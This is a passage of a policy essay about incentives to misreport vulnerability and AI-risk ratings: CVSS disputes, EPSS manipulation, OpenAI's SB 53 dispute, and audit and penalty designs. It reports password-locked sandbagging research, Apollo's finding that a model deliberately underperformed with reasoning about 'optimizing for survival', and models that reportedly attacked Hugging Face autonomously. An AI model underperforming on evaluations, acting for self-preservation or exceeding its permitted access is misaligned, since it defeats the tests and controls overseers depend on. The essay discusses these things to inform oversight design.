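Some people benefit when a harmless flaw or model looks dangerous. For example, a company that sells security tools can sell more if its customers' lists of urgent flaws are longer. Its figures may still be right, but the best protection against exaggeration is to use figures that outsiders can reproduce.

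For an AI developer, a danger rating can also serve as advertising. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that this was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the rating also required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before the release, so the company's own explanation, that it was taking a precaution, fits the facts at least as well. Advertising would be a more plausible explanation if a developer announced a dangerous ability and restricted nothing.

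Officials also have a reason to exaggerate. If an official labels a flaw "not automatable" and attackers then automate the attack, everyone can see the mistake. If the official wrongly labels it "automatable", staff at many agencies work overtime, and nobody is likely to trace that back to the label. Choosing "automatable" when in doubt is honest if the rule requires officials to resolve doubts that way, but an official who believes the flaw is not automatable and chooses that label to avoid blame is misclassifying it.

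### Honest disagreement over severity scores

Disputes over CVSS ratings, which score the severity of software flaws, are the largest body of related evidence. These disputes are only an analogy, because CVSS doesn't forecast attacks. An organization that issues CVE numbers, often the software's maker, can rate a flaw itself, and the US National Vulnerability Database may publish a different rating.

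*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares two sources' ratings of 44,180 flaws. For 194 of 266 issuers (73%), the ratings of the median flaw differed on at least one of the eight properties that determine the score. Most differences concerned attack complexity, whether a victim must act, and impact. The first two are also part of the formula that reproduces most of CISA's automation labels, so similar disagreements could change patch deadlines.

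Self-interest cannot explain all of these differences in ratings. Some issuers gave different ratings to flaws they had described in identical words. Among the 20 issuers that account for most of the data, VulDB had the largest typical disagreement, three properties out of eight. VulDB is a vulnerability database that doesn't make the software it rates. Zhang and colleagues asked the people responsible and found that some differences came from human error and others were justified. Disagreement has declined since 2025.

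People also work backwards from the score they want. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), participants rated common weaknesses, including servers that reveal information about their software. Most evaluations of that weakness came out as medium severity, but 9.2% came out as no severity. One participant who thought a score was too high lowered it by arbitrarily stating that the attacker needed physical access. The participant had nothing to gain, but a company that wanted a later deadline could do the same, and the two records would look alike.

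The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, faced the opposite problem. In late 2024 they rated a flaw in curl "low", but CISA gave it a CVSS score of 9.1, or "critical". *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), a blog post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how he asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3. Within 90 minutes CISA had cut it to 3.4 without explanation. Stenberg blames haste and a lack of knowledge about the software. He also reports hearing of users whose contracts require them to handle such alerts within a set number of days, so a wrong score can already create a legal duty.

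The curl team discussed entering fake scores to stop CISA from adding its own, but decided that this would be close to lying. An earlier post, daniel.haxx.se (2023), mentions other well-known open-source projects that never issue CVEs for flaws they consider low or medium. These flaws therefore cannot receive inflated scores, but they also cannot receive an EPSS score or enter the KEV catalog, so a wrong "low" rating would be hard for anyone else to notice.

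### Manipulating scores and tests

There is some direct evidence that an outsider can influence an exploit-prediction score. In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) describes choosing an obscure flaw and faking signs of public interest in exploiting it. The flaw's EPSS score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st to the 51st percentile.

These scores must be percentages, because a flaw with a 10% probability would rank in the top few percent, not below the middle. The probability therefore rose by 0.04 percentage points, far too little to reach a legal cut-off of 10%. The test covered only one flaw. Ikar accepts that something else could have caused the change, although the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. His employer, Morphisec, sells a competing way to manage risk.

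He also tried only to raise the score, while a company avoiding a deadline would want to lower it. Lowering it is probably harder, because the company can't remove what other people have published. The method is better suited to a seller who wants a flaw to look urgent, or an attacker who wants defenders to waste time on the wrong flaw.

A model may also perform below its real ability in a capability evaluation. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers could train a model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. A dishonest company could use this method to keep a model's score below a threshold. There is no public evidence that a company has done so.

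A model may also underperform without its developer intending it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when the test gave it no goal that would explain this. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. These were not hacking tests, but if a model did the same in one, its developer could report a misleading score in good faith.

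Refusals have a similar effect and are easier to correct. In one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, which lowered its score. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A regulator could require the same in hacking tests.

### Clusters just below a limit

In other regulated fields, misreporting sometimes leaves a visible pattern. Chinese cities used to get credit for each "blue-sky day", when their air pollution index was no higher than 100. The economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found that about half the cities reported suspicious data, with too many readings just inside the limit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. They systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher.

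Clusters just below a threshold do not always reflect dishonesty. Many French companies legally stay at 49 employees because extra legal duties begin at 50. Likewise, a developer that stops training a model just below California's threshold of 10^26 operations has not lied.

FedRAMP could look for clusters in providers' impact ratings. A likely exploitable, internet-reachable flaw should become a reportable incident if it is rated N4, but not if it is rated N3. If one provider rated far more flaws N3 and far fewer N4 than similar services did, FedRAMP would have a reason to examine its individual ratings.

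### The accusation against OpenAI under SB 53

The closest thing to a real case concerns California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group accepted the model's "High" cybersecurity rating but argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

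OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It said its framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that the model had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

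OpenAI had applied two standards of proof to one model. It treated the model as "High" in hacking because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because tests had not shown any. The second judgment decided whether the safeguards applied. This does not prove bad faith, and OpenAI published both judgments. But when a duty applies only if two conditions are met, a company can avoid it by concluding that the condition that is harder to measure has not been met.

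The Midas Project returned to the point in July, after the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that several experts also thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Johnston agreed, but acknowledged that vague wording left room for dispute. The definition of "Critical" covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough.

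In September the group alleged at least three more breaches. In May, OpenAI had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including cyber offense and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under its older framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied.

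The September allegation is easier to check because anyone can see whether a system card contains a tier, but a missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessment. The February allegation has a further weakness, because it is unclear how far SB 53 made the older framework binding. In February, Nolan described the framework's commitments as legally binding, but in July called the framework voluntary.

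No known ruling settles either accusation. In late September, California subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November, the state sued the company. According to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

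*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. General laws can fill such a gap, but here the state used them only after an attack.

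### Rules that are expensive to game

Economists and computer scientists study this behavior as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school admits children on this basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's mathematical model, the school announces its rule first, and parents then buy the books whenever admission is worth more to them than the books cost.

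Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a place is worth $1,000 to parents, and a book costs $10. Parents will buy up to 100 books to get a place. If the school sets its cut-off at 100, families with almost no books will get in. If it sets the cut-off at 200, only families that already had 100 or more will find it worth reaching. The school then selects the right children again, but a family with 120 books must spend $800 on 80 useless ones. The school could avoid this waste by using evidence that is harder to buy, such as an interview with the child.

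FedRAMP's presumption about automation works like the higher cut-off. A provider can easily write that an attack is unlikely, so the presumption gives that statement no weight. The provider needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a test showing that the service rejects every file of the vulnerable type. Honest providers, too, must produce this evidence or hurry to fix harmless flaws. A dishonest provider can still get around the presumption by claiming that the vulnerable code never runs, or by lowering the impact rating.

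Keeping the rule secret is less reliable because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, details can leak and people can often work out a rule from its results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people who don't know the rule still try to improve their outcomes. An AI developer that asked the NSA to evaluate several models against a classified threshold would learn something about the threshold from each answer.

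### Checking labels after the fact

A regulator could have independent AI agents attack a random sample of the flaws that a provider labeled "not exploitable". In ExploitGym, the strongest model exploited roughly 27% of the flaws that were probably exploitable. If the regulator's agents did equally well and re-tested 10% of the labels, each false label would have about a 2.7% chance of discovery, which is below the 5% needed in the first example. Re-testing 20% would raise the chance to about 5.4%. Anthropic's Windows tests cost an average of about $750 per flaw, so checking 200 labels out of 1,000 would cost about $150,000.

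The tester must not depend on the company it checks. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this kind of independence in Gujarat. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI agents could also repeat security tests, but they would need a realistic copy of the service and much better isolation than OpenAI's models had.

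Re-testing misses flaws that the agent can't exploit but a human expert or a later model can. It can also produce unfair accusations, because a successful attack today doesn't show that the label was wrong six months ago. The regulator could partly solve this by also running a model that was available when the provider wrote the label.

Comparing labels with later attacks costs less, since the data already exists. Suppose attackers eventually exploit one in every 1,000 flaws that providers label "not exploitable". A provider with 2,000 such labels should expect about two attacks, and the chance of eight or more through bad luck alone is about 0.1%. Eight attacks would therefore justify an investigation, though a single attack would prove little about intent. Comparing providers over the same period also accounts for new AI models, which affect every provider's labels.

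This method is slow and works only after some customers have been harmed. It misses attacks that nobody detects, so a provider with poor monitoring can look better than a careful one. It can also be unfair to a provider whose customers are unusually attractive targets.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and honest mistakes

The US False Claims Act can raise both the penalty and the chance of detection. It lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a cloud provider that avoided AI tests so as not to learn the results could be liable. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. If a false label led to a recovery of $1.5 million, an engineer who sued over it could receive $225,000 or more.

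The government has already used the False Claims Act against a false security self-assessment. The defense contractor MORSECORP gave the Pentagon a cybersecurity score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, but it corrected the record only after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The score measured general security controls rather than the exploitability of individual flaws, but companies have the same incentive to misreport both.

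Such cases often take years, and the government must show that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay. The act doesn't help against a federal agency that mislabels its own machines, or a company that receives no federal money. A word like "likely" also lets defendants argue that they sincerely held their view. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a defendant's actual beliefs are relevant, so internal messages could decide a case about an exploitability label.

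Heavy penalties can also make honest companies behave worse. If every wrong "no" risks a lawsuit, staff may answer "yes" to everything or avoid writing down their doubts. A law can reduce this fear by protecting companies that recorded their reasons at the time, used current tools and corrected the mistake promptly. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53's ban on misleading claims also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

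Such protection will also shield some careless companies that keep tidy paperwork, and it does little about invented evidence unless someone checks the underlying logs. Requiring prompt correction of errors helps. Under that requirement, MORSECORP would have lost its protection by waiting after the consultant's warning, even if its original score had been an honest mistake.

### A duty to test instead of guessing

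A law could also require companies to have an AI agent try to exploit a flaw before they label it "not exploitable". Companies would then no longer benefit from not knowing whether a flaw is exploitable. At $750 per flaw, testing all 50,000 flaws would be too expensive, at $37.5 million, but testing only the 500 whose labels affect the most urgent deadlines would cost $375,000.

The main weakness is that a company can easily make the attack fail by choosing an old model, giving it little time or leaving its refusals in place. The law would have to set minimums for the model's ability, the number of varied attempts and the budget, and update them as models improve. Smaller companies would also need access to models that developers currently restrict to vetted users.

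Even a thorough failed test is weak evidence that no attacker could succeed, so it shouldn't justify a later deadline by itself. A successful test is much more useful, because the company can no longer claim that it didn't know. The law should require companies to keep logs of every attempt. Otherwise a company could run ten tests, delete the log of the one that succeeded and file the other nine.
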